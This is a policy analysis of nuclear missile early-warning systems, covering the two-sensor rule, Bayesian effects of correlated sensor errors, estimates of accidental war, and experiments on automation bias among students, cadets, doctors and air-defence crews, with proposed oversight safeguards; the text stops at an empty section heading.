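The military calls the two-sensor rule dual phenomenology. In *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Marsh (1985) explains that the rule reduces the risk of mistaking a natural event for a launch. The satellite responds to heat and the radar to solid objects, so few harmless events trigger both. A forest fire produces no radar echo from the edge of space, and the satellite would detect no burning motor on a piece of debris.

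Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defense secretary, studied such errors in 1987. According to a summary in *NC3 is there a ghost in the machine* (2018), he thought redundant sensors were very unlikely to give false reports on the same day, but warned that the system could cause its own failure if the sensors were vulnerable to the same fault.

Two sensors of the same kind offer less protection. In the American instruction that Hayes analysed, theatre missile warning gets its best rating only where two satellites view the whole area from different angles. The second angle helps to locate a missile. A reflection that dazzles one satellite would probably miss the other, but both would detect the same burning fuel depot.

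Even two different kinds of sensor can confirm only that a rocket is there. In 1995, Russian radars detected a research rocket off Norway. A satellite watching that area of sea could have confirmed the detection without showing what the rocket was for.

The second kind of sensor is not always available either. The American instruction gives a sensor network its top grade once it covers 75 percent of the threat area, so there can be places where only one kind would detect a launch. Richter and Tom (2026) point out in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* that cruise missiles and bombers give off much less heat than ballistic missiles, so satellites may not be able to confirm them. Waiting also takes time. Marsh estimated that a second detection would come 5.5 to 9.5 minutes after launch. If a submarine's missile landed after 12 minutes, a president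 who insisted on confirmation might have no time left to decide.

### What the second alarm adds

Bayes' rule shows how much an alarm should change someone's estimate of the danger. In its odds form, the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if an attack is under way, divided by the probability of seeing it if there is no attack.

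The numbers in this example don't describe any real system. On an ordinary day, the odds of an attack are 1 to 1,000,000. Each sensor detects a real attack with probability 0.99 and gives a false alarm with probability 0.001, so one alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 ÷ 0.001 = 990. The alarm raises the odds to about 1 to 1,000, a probability of about 0.1 percent. Even from such a good sensor, the alarm is almost certainly false, because attacks are much rarer than false alarms.

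If the radar's errors are independent of the satellite's, a radar alarm multiplies the odds of attack by a further factor of 990. The combined ratio is about 980,000, and the probability of attack is close to 50 percent.

But suppose that both sensors' data pass through the same software, and that whenever the satellite gives a false alarm, the radar does too half the time. The probability of two false alarms is then 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005, instead of one in a million. A real attack still triggers both alarms with probability 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. Two alarms are therefore about 1,960 times as likely during an attack as without one (0.98 ÷ 0.0005), and the probability of attack is only 0.2 percent. The second alarm roughly doubles the odds of attack instead of multiplying them by 990.

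In a crisis, the odds of an attack before any alarm might be 1 to 1,000. Two independent alarms would then raise the probability of attack to about 99.9 percent, while two alarms with the shared fault would raise it to about 66 percent. The table shows the effect of different amounts of overlap, which is how often the second sensor gives a false alarm when the first has.

| Overlap | Likelihood ratio of two alarms | Probability of attack, ordinary day | Probability of attack, crisis |
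|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 980,000 | about 50% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 98,000 | 9% | 99% |
| 10% | 9,800 | 1% | 91% |
| 50% | 1,960 | 0.2% | 66% |
| 100% | 980 | 0.1% | about 50% |

An overlap of 1 percent reduces the probability on an ordinary day from 50 to 9 percent. With complete overlap, the second alarm adds no evidence.

If the sensors are independent, the absence of an alarm from one of them is also evidence. If the satellite gives an alarm but the radar doesn't, even though a missile should be in its view, the ratio is 990 × (0.01 ÷ 0.999), or about 10. Even in a crisis, the probability of attack would then be only about 1 percent. The officers who rejected the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 relied on evidence of this kind. However, an officer who insists on two alarms will miss more real attacks, about 2 percent in this example, compared with 1 percent for a single sensor.

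### What a single score leaves out

A program that wrongly treats the two sensors as independent would give the wrong probability even if its arithmetic were correct, and nothing on the screen would reveal the mistake. On an ordinary day, it would report a 50 percent probability of attack when the correct figure was 0.2 percent. In a crisis, it would put the chance of a false alarm at one in a thousand when it was one in three.

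Human approval doesn't correct this if the person sees only the score. An officer who forwards every alert scored above 95 percent will forward the false ones as readily as the true ones. The approval has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged, even though the log appears to show that a satellite, a radar and a person all confirmed the alert. The officer can add evidence only by using information the program did not use, such as what the radar crew reports in a call or the fact that the satellite's software is new.

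A national leader could be in the same position. Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, imagines a fully automated chain from the sensors to a confident recommendation. A human would technically still be in the loop, but the leader would have nothing else to go on. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that people who don't know how an AI system reached its conclusion can't be certain it is correct. They also can't estimate the system's likelihood ratio from first principles, and would have to rely on its past record.

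A president can also count political tension twice. In the crisis example with the shared fault, the program reports 66 percent after raising the starting odds a thousandfold because of the crisis. The president may assume that this figure reflects only the sensors and conclude that the real danger is greater because relations are so bad. Raising the odds a thousandfold again would turn 66 percent into 99.95 percent.

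NORAD's own procedure may once have made a similar mistake possible. Bruce Blair wrote in *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993) that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive signs from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) quote the passage in the *Appendix and Supplement* to their study of inadvertent nuclear war. In a serious crisis the intelligence would probably be positive already, so a single false alarm from the satellites or radars could produce a high-confidence assessment. In the example above, one alarm during a crisis means only an even chance of attack. A president who heard "high confidence" and then judged an attack even more likely because of the crisis would be counting the crisis twice.

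Blair also reported that, in a crisis, NORAD would treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it. Sabotage was a reasonable concern, but sensors also fail on their own, so an outage is much weaker evidence of an attack than an alarm is. Russian practice may loosen in a crisis too. Barrett and colleagues cite an account in which Russian forces can issue an attack signal using only radar data, though with stricter criteria and longer tracking. Blair was describing Cold War practice, and today's rules are secret, but if they are similar, the two-sensor rule is weakest when leaders are most likely to believe a false alarm.

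### Estimates of accidental war

The best public figures on American false alarms are the NORAD data that Marsh obtained for 1977 to 1983. They list 17,796 routine missile conferences, 999 conferences to evaluate possible threats, and six threat assessment conferences. The yearly number of possible threats rose from 43 to 255. Marsh attributes the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference, so it doesn't show that the equipment was getting worse.

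Marsh treated the six threat assessment conferences as a rate of about one serious false alarm a year. If a president were willing to launch on evidence from one kind of sensor, an accidental war could therefore come after as little as a year. If the president required two kinds, two false alarms would have to overlap for long enough to carry out a launch. Marsh assumed that the alarms arrived independently and at random. For land-based missiles, the second alarm would have to come within 27 minutes of the first, and a year has 525,600 minutes:

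probability ≈ 27 ÷ 525,600 ≈ 0.00005

At one alarm a year, such a coincidence would happen about once in 19,500 years. Marsh concluded that the United States would probably never launch by accident under this policy.

That conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that the two kinds of evidence fail independently. If one false alarm in 100 came from a fault affecting both, the expected wait would be about 100 years. Marsh's own account casts doubt on the assumption, because the sensor sites reportedly had no sign of a launch in any of the six cases. The errors therefore probably arose in computers or communications, which different sensors are most likely to share.

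In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) studied crises in which they thought both superpowers would feel forced to launch on warning. Using NORAD's data, they estimated about a 50 percent chance that a lengthy crisis would include a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. They didn't estimate how often such crises happen.

Barrett and colleagues did include the probability of a crisis in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013). They multiplied the yearly rate of each kind of false alarm by the probability that officers would take it to the leader and the probability that the leader would launch, then added the results for the United States and Russia. Their median estimate of the chance of inadvertent war was 0.9 percent a year and the mean was 2 percent, with a 90 percent range from 0.02 to 7 percent. About half the mean risk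 came from crises, although their assumptions implied an average of only about 14 hours of crisis between the two countries each year.

These estimates are a better guide to where the danger lies than to how large it is. For calm periods, Barrett and colleagues had only one case of a leader facing a mistaken warning, Yeltsin in 1995, who did not launch. Their formula converts that case into an average launch probability of one in three. For crises, they had no cases and treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. They also assumed that false alarms were independent and still as frequent as in 1977 to 1983. They acknowledge that some inputs are probably too high and that failures missing from the model could make the total too low.

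The absence of such a war so far doesn't rule out the median estimate, which implies about a 70 percent chance of 40 years without one. The US government may not have a better estimate, since Barrett found in *False Alarms, True Dangers?* that it appears to have no consistently used method for assessing the risk.

### How two sensors come to share an error

The American warning system already guards against the simplest kind of double counting. According to Hayes, it sends data about each event over a fast link and a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack, and the receiving centre deletes the second copy. If a theatre warning crew reports one missile under two track numbers, the crew has to cancel one immediately. These duplicates are fairly easy to find because they describe the same event in the same way. It is much harder to notice that two real sensors have made the same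 mistake.

| What the sensors share | How one fault can cause two alarms | How to keep them separate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Both models learn from the same unrealistic simulations | Train each model on different data | Each model has fewer examples |
| Code | A bug in one shared routine distorts both tracks | Have separate teams write the software | More money, and both teams may still make the same mistake |
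| Time source | A wrong clock makes known objects appear in unexpected places | Use separate clocks and compare them | More equipment and more disagreements to resolve |
| Vendor | One faulty update changes both programs | Use two companies and update on different dates | Higher prices, and one program is always out of date |
| One model reading both feeds | A satellite alarm makes the model more willing to accept a weak radar echo | Produce a verdict for each sensor before merging | Launches that are faint to both sensors are harder to detect |

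Small errors in a shared clock can matter because a satellite in low orbit travels about 7.5 km every second. If the clock is ten seconds wrong, the satellite will appear about 75 km from its predicted position, and every radar that uses the clock may report an unknown object.

A model that reads both feeds is the hardest case because sharing data between the sensors is also useful. After a satellite alarm, the software can point the radar at the right part of the sky and accept a weaker echo there. Suppose this raises the radar's false-alarm probability from 0.001 to 0.05. The radar will detect some missiles it would otherwise have missed, but the likelihood ratio of its alarm falls from 990 to about 20. The alarm is still useful evidence, but it is much weaker confirmation than the two-sensor rule was meant to provide.

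Richter and Tom describe several Chinese studies, some by authors linked to the military, that use machine learning to combine measurements from different sensors into one verdict. They warn that this can make it harder to trace a detection to a particular sensor, and that operators short of time may rely on a confident verdict instead of waiting for two separate assessments. They conclude that China probably lacks a robust two-sensor rule. The evidence for this is thin, as they partly concede, because journal articles don't reveal what warning crews do. However, they cite an analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, whose authors worried mainly about missing a real attack, which would be a reason to favour merging sensor data.

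Richter and Tom's signs of a working two-sensor rule would also help a drafter elsewhere. They include a separate algorithm for each type of sensor and a merged result that is only advisory. With both in place, a warning centre could keep most of the benefits of fusion, as long as nobody counted the merged result as a third confirmation. This would be somewhat slower, and two algorithms trained on the same data could still make the same error.

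Engineers already have methods for finding shared faults. *Techniques to Evaluate the Importance of Common Cause Degradation* (Darby, 2011), written at Sandia National Laboratories, examines how the same kind of ageing could cause many nuclear weapons to fail together. A government could require a similar analysis for warning software, starting with a list of everything the two sensor chains have in common.

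### The case for letting software combine the evidence

Shared errors are not a good reason to have people combine the evidence by intuition. An officer who hears that a satellite and a radar agree may feel almost certain of an attack, without considering how rare attacks are or how often the two sensors fail together. A well-made program can account for both. With the 50 percent overlap in the example, it would correctly calculate a 0.2 percent probability of an attack on an ordinary day, far below the officer's intuitive estimate.

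In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016) developed a mathematical model for deciding when to warn a leader, in which the signals can be "independent or correlated". Sensor fusion has practical advantages. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to reduce false alarms and speed up confirmation by combining sensor data. Richter and Tom, despite their worries about China, accept that combining data can reduce the effect of noise in any one sensor and keep the system working if one fails.

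This is a strong argument, but someone still has to give the program a figure for how much the errors overlap. Engineers can count how often both sensors have given false alarms together, but such events are rare. With a false-alarm probability of 0.001 and an overlap of 1 percent, they would expect only one joint false alarm in 100,000 harmless events, and a software update could make the old count irrelevant. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* describes the general problem that the evidence behind such probabilities may be so limited that the figures are "fuzzy".

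A display should therefore show a range of probabilities. If engineers know only that the overlap is between 1 and 50 percent, two alarms on an ordinary day mean a probability of attack between 0.2 and 9 percent. A president could reasonably wait at either end of that range. In a crisis the range would be 66 to 99 percent, which is much less helpful, because the chance that the alarm is false could be anywhere from one in three to one in 100. To narrow it, the president would need evidence from a source that shares nothing with the first two, and might not have time to get it. The display should also show the starting odds separately from the sensors' likelihood ratio, so that everyone can see whether the program has already allowed for the crisis.

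An oversight rule would have to require that at least two physically different sensor chains stay separate until each has produced its own result, and that everything they share be listed. Any combined probability would have to be reported with the starting odds and the assumed overlap in the chains' errors. Officers could not count political tension, a lost sensor or that combined probability as the second confirmation.

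## How often people catch a machine's mistake

An officer's approval makes a warning more credible only if the officer would refuse some warnings. To measure how often people refuse, psychologists give volunteers a mostly reliable machine, make it fail on purpose, and count how many notice. The volunteers have included students, pilots, military cadets and doctors.

In these experiments, automation bias leads people to act on a wrong alert or to miss an event because the machine raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject a machine's output even though it is more reliable than their own judgment. None of the volunteers faced anything like a nuclear alarm, so their error rates don't apply directly to a warning centre, but the experiments show which safeguards tend to fail.

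### Students with perfect gauges

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in 1999 that researchers on automation bias still cite. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) called it the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. In the experiment, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report for NASA, eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They tracked a target with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered a red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the aid was not completely reliable but the gauges and the map were always right.

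Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events. Students followed the wrong instructions 65 percent of the time, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of them, and almost a quarter followed all six.

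The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. Because the aid prevented more errors than it caused, it would be worth using in many jobs. In missile warning, though, the main reason for keeping a person in the loop is to catch the machine's rare failures, and students with the aid did much worse on the events where it failed.

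These figures also give a rough idea of how strong a person's approval is as evidence of an attack. The students responded correctly to about 94 percent of events when the aid was right, and followed it on 65 percent when it was wrong. If warning officers behaved the same way, their approval would be only about 1.4 times as likely for a real attack as for a false alarm (0.94 ÷ 0.65). In the earlier example, the same ratio for an alarm from one good sensor was 990. Officers are better trained than students and would probably do better, but there seems to be no public figure for them.

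Professional training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In a related trial that Aviation Today reported, researchers reminded pilots before a simulated flight that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. When a false fire message appeared, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire. A government therefore can't rely on its officers' own answers to find out whether they check alerts.

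### A little knowledge of AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested whether people who know more about AI are more careful with it. They studied 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

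People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent for people with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

The advice was often right, so a changed answer was not always a mistake. The curve shows how willing people were to take advice, and only indirectly measures bias. The decline at the top of the AI background scale also depends on relatively few people, since three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 out of 1. Skill at the task also mattered. People who had identified every practice picture correctly changed their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who had identified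 none.

If the curve is right, a short introduction to AI could make officers more trusting without teaching them when to doubt. The survey compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course, so it can't confirm this. Still, a rule that requires only "AI training" could be met by a course that takes officers up to the peak of the curve but not past it.

### West Point cadets and civilians

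*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used the same aircraft task in a rare experiment on future officers. It compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 civilians from the earlier survey. The civilians were all 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. They practised on five pictures without time pressure and learned after each one whether they were right. In each of ten test rounds, they then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft with some features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, they received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst after their first answer. They read a short description of this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested. Participants then confirmed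 or changed their answer.

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Practice pictures identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Answers changed after advice, according to the paper's tables | 14% | 23% |
| Answers changed after advice, according to its text | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Answers changed when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Answers changed when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
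| Wrong AI advice followed, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Wrong AI advice followed, as a share of easier rounds where that advice was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The paper gives two sets of figures for how often people changed their answers and does not explain why the rates in the text are about half those in the tables. The rates in the text may leave out some of the rounds. Cadets changed their answers 56 percent as often as civilians in one set and 61 percent as often in the other, so the comparison between the groups is similar whichever set is correct.

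The two rates for following wrong advice differ because they have different denominators. The 3.9 percent for cadets is a share of all rounds, including those in which the advice was right and nobody could be misled. The 8.3 percent is the better measure of how often a cadet accepts a false report.

Cadets also responded more to whether the adviser was described as well tested, while civilians hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. This is encouraging, but it did not help the cadets in the experiment, because the researchers had assigned the descriptions at random and the "well-tested" adviser was no more likely to be right. Responding to such assurances makes officers safer only if the assurances are accurate. If a supplier exaggerated its testing, those officers would trust the software too much.

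Kahn and colleagues conclude that military education and exposure to AI can help people judge when to rely on it, but there are other possible explanations. The civilians scored 52 percent in practice, barely better than guessing between two answers, and people who can't do a task have good reason to accept advice. The civilians also took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become everyday tools. The researchers argue that this change made little difference to the average person, but they had no civilian group from 2025 to test it.

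The researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and AI background, and the cadets still followed wrong advice less often. That weakens the objection about skill, although five practice pictures measure skill only roughly. It also weakens the researchers' own explanation, because after these adjustments, knowing more about AI did not predict who would resist wrong advice. Something else about West Point or the people who go there may have protected the cadets.

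The paper also reports that both groups showed algorithm aversion, rejecting correct advice, in about 45 percent of the easier rounds. This figure is almost certainly too high. The advice was right in only about half of the rounds, so people would have had to reject nearly all the correct advice. The count seems to include everyone who kept their first answer, even those whose answer already agreed with the advice.

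The experiment also differed from a nuclear alarm in important ways. The cadets faced no consequences for a wrong answer, and they had not spent months watching the adviser get everything right. Because they had to examine a picture in every round, the experiment could not show whether they would have missed an aircraft that the machine failed to report.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Doctors resemble warning officers more closely than students do, since they make serious judgments for a living and many already work with AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations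 from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

Physicians who received the planted errors scored 73 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for the others. Since half of the recommendations they received were sound, the drop on the faulty ones was probably about twice as large. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that using the chatbot was optional, but about 70 percent chose to use it. Voluntary use and 20 hours of training were therefore not enough to protect physicians from the chatbot's errors.

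*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which the effect was even larger. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

Two smaller experiments found that experience gave much better protection. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of breast scans with right or wrong estimates of the cancer risk. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans where AI had sometimes marked a harmless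 feature.

| Participants | What they had to get right | With correct advice or none | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | Rating a mammogram | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | Rating a mammogram | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Early-stage trainees | Choosing the next step for a breast patient | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced trainees | Choosing the next step for a breast patient | 90.7% | 89.3% |
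| Inexperienced readers | Calling a brain scan unremarkable | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Very experienced readers | Calling a brain scan unremarkable | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The brain scans are the closest match to a false missile alarm, because the machine reported a danger that wasn't there. The most experienced readers ignored it completely, but there were too few of them to support a general rule. The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study were much easier to mislead, perhaps because the ten correct suggestions at the start had made them less careful.

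It is hard to say which kind of expert a missile-warning officer would resemble. Crews see enough real launches to become very good at telling a rocket from a fire, but even the most senior officer is inexperienced at judging whether a launch is a nuclear attack.

AI tools sometimes give wrong advice, but they also prevent mistakes. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an AI assistant with 13 family doctors in 260 simulated consultations. The doctors could name up to three diagnoses, and the correct one was among them 75 percent of the time with the assistant and 62 percent without. The study was linked through its authors to Medsys AI, the assistant's maker.

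When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 56 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for doctors who could not see it. The difference was not statistically significant. The second group made the program's mistake without seeing its suggestion, presumably because the same misleading symptoms caused both errors. A human reviewer and a program can therefore share errors, just as two sensors can, even when the reviewer thinks independently.

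### Why a better machine gets less scrutiny

People tend to check a machine less as it becomes more reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

People miss a machine's mistakes partly because checking rarely finds one. Suppose an operator needs one minute to compare an alert with the original readings. If one alert in ten is wrong, the operator finds an error after about ten minutes of checking, but if one in 10,000 is wrong, it takes about 167 hours. An operator who stops checking saves a lot of time, will probably suffer no consequences for years, and may even be praised by managers for working fast.

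A more accurate program can make the whole arrangement safer even if operators catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose an old program is wrong once in 100 verdicts and operators catch 80 percent of its errors, so that two errors per 1,000 verdicts get through. A new program is wrong once in 1,000, but operators have come to trust it and catch only 20 percent of its errors, so 0.8 per 1,000 get through. Officials may assume, however, that operators still catch 80 percent. They would then expect only 0.2 errors per 1,000 to get through and underestimate the risk by a factor of four.

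The remaining errors may also be harder to recognise, because better software removes the obvious ones. A crew using the American filter for false missile tracks has more time for each remaining track, but less practice in rejecting false ones.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, reports that people are also more likely to defer to an algorithm when its output is harder to check independently. A program that merges many sources into a single verdict therefore encourages reliance, both because it is usually right and because an officer can't easily find out when it is wrong.

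### The Patriot and the USS Vincennes

Telling officers to distrust the machine isn't a solution either. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both use radar to find and track aircraft and missiles, and can fire by themselves unless a person stops them. The technology is similar, but the Army taught its crews to rely on the system, while the Navy put more weight on human judgment.

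During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them the system misidentified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, a person had to approve the shot, and did. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default because crews have very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. Their training emphasised routine drills over judgment, and the system had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. One researcher concluded that a semi-automatic system with poorly trained staff is "de facto a fully automated system".

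A pledge to keep a human in the loop would not have prevented these deaths, because the Patriot crews were already formally in it. The causes went beyond individual carelessness. A Pentagon advisory board that reviewed the incidents in 2005 also blamed the system's operating philosophy, displays and software.

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending towards them. They were already fighting Iranian boats, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark.

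The crew of the Vincennes may have rejected the Aegis system's output or failed to recognise what it showed. Writers often cite the incident as a case of algorithm aversion, and Kahn and colleagues describe the crew as having rejected the output. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, however, write that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. If the officers read the correct altitude and decided that the system was wrong, they were averse to the algorithm, and more trust in Aegis would have helped. If they expected an attack and misread the display, they may not have known that they were contradicting it. They would then have needed a clearer display or someone to read the altitude aloud.

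Either way, the officers had accurate data and still reached the wrong conclusion. The same could happen in a warning centre if software correctly labelled an object as space debris and frightened officers treated it as a missile. Officers who distrust the software could also dismiss a correct warning of a real attack. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was right to doubt his computer in 1983, but an officer who learns from his story to distrust computers in general could make either mistake.

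How people act when they are unsure also matters. A 1991 Navy training manual warned sailors that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might be faulty. But it also told them that if time was short and they had received no correct reply, they must assume the contact was an enemy. A ship may need such a rule to survive, but in nuclear warning it would lead people to treat uncertainty as evidence of an attack.

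### Training, second opinions and reminders

A second experiment in Skitka's report provides the best evidence on simple remedies. In it, 144 students did the same flight task, some alone and some in pairs. One group received the usual instructions, another was told that they must verify every instruction from the aid, and a third was also taught about automation bias and how to avoid it. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" with each of the aid's instructions.

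Students who had learned about the bias still followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, or more than four in ten, compared with 3.8 for those with ordinary training. The order to verify and the reminder on the screen made no significant difference. None of the measures reduced the number of events that students missed when the aid did not announce them.

Adding a co-pilot did not help either, as pairs made as many errors as students who worked alone. The co-pilot shared responsibility for watching the instruments but also had arithmetic problems to solve. Nuclear procedures often rely on two people too, and officers who share the work and look at the same verdict may each assume that the other has checked it. Giving one officer the separate sensor readings but not the verdict would make the second opinion more independent.

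### Forming a view before seeing the verdict

An officer who sees the AI's verdict first may look only for readings that support it. One remedy is to have the officer assess the readings before seeing the verdict. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), people interpreted medical images before they saw the AI's decision and could then revise their answer. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, or by 9.6 points for students.

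The cadets and civilians also gave their own answers before they received advice. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in an estimated 8 percent of cases and the civilians in an estimated 18 percent, compared with 65 percent for Skitka's students, who did not answer first. This suggests that answering first helps people resist wrong advice, but the tasks were too different to show how much of the gap it explains. People who have committed to an answer may also stick to it when the machine is right, so the officer should be free to change the answer but should have to record the reason for the change.

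If officers' first answers are recorded, an inspector could also compare them with the software's verdicts and the final decisions to see how often officers disagreed with the software and whether changing their minds made them more accurate. A log of final approvals alone can't show this. The main drawback is that recording a first answer takes time, and there may be very little of it in a nuclear alarm.

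### Showing the data and the doubt

Officers need raw data on the screen to catch errors, but the experiments suggest that the data alone isn't enough. Skitka's students had perfectly accurate gauges and still usually followed the wrong instruction. The pilots could have checked the other signs of an engine fire. To be useful, the readings have to be part of a task that officers can't complete without them. For example, the system could keep the release button locked until an officer enters what the radar has detected.

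Displays of uncertainty have a similar weakness. Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, asked eight pathologists to examine 115 throat tissue samples, once alone and once with AI. The AI gave a confidence percentage, a label of "high" or "low", and a map of the areas that had influenced its prediction. With this help, the pathologists recognised 89 percent of the invasive cancers, up from 83 percent.

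However, the AI and the pathologists together missed cancer in six of the samples. In four of those, pathologists had recognised the cancer when they worked alone. The AI's confidence was low for all six, which should have warned them, but the less experienced pathologists followed its prediction anyway. People who use such a system need to know what to do when confidence is low. A warning centre could require a specific step when the score is low, such as a call to the radar site, instead of leaving the officer to decide how worried to be.

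### Seeded false alarms

Another option is to insert false alarms into an officer's work and record how many the officer catches. This gives the officer practice in rejecting wrong verdicts and lets the command measure the catch rate instead of assuming it. If people check more carefully when a machine's accuracy varies, occasional planted errors should keep them alert, though this argument is indirect. The tests should also include simulated launches that the software appears to miss, because Skitka's training had no effect on errors of that kind.

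Test alarms seeded into a nuclear warning system could set off a real alert, as NORAD's simulated attack did in 1979. Advance notice, which NORAD later gave before a test, makes this less likely but would remove the surprise. The safest compromise is probably to run unannounced tests on consoles disconnected from the live network. Officers would know they were in an exercise and might be more careful than usual, so the results would have to count as an optimistic estimate of how often they catch mistakes.

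### Do explanations help?

The Pentagon has asked for transparent reasoning in its planned tool for missile threats, but the evidence so far on software that explains its verdicts is disappointing. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Cusacovich and colleagues similarly write that explainability alone does not reliably prevent overreliance.

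An explanation can increase trust just by sounding reasonable. Suppose software mistakes a burning fuel depot for a missile and adds that "the heat signature matches a known missile and the location is near a launch site". Both statements may be true, and an officer may feel that reading them amounts to checking the verdict. But the explanation includes no evidence against the verdict. It would be more useful to know that the heat source hasn't moved for 40 seconds, or that a radar with a clear view has detected nothing.

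Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI, according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite. The most effective designs make people question the output and check it independently. In missile warning, an explanation should therefore include the strongest evidence against the verdict and point to particular readings that the officer can open. The officials who stopped the boarding of a Chinese ship in 2026 found the chatbot's error by going back over the report, and a more persuasive account of the chatbot's reasoning might have discouraged them from looking.

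An oversight requirement would have to ensure that officers learn how the software fails and record their own assessment of the separate sensor readings before they see its output. It would also have to treat their approval as a safeguard only if regular unannounced tests, including both false alarms and missed launches, have measured how often they catch the software's mistakes.

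## How many minutes there are, and who gets the minutes AI saves

Comparing sensor readings, recording a first judgment and telephoning a radar site all take time, and a missile's flight leaves very little. Experts disagree about how long an American president would have to decide. Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* gives two or three minutes at best. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, said about six in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, and the Congressional Research Service reports that analysts expect less than 10. The differences matter because advocates of AI in early warning promise that it will give leaders more time to decide.

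### A time budget for two attacks

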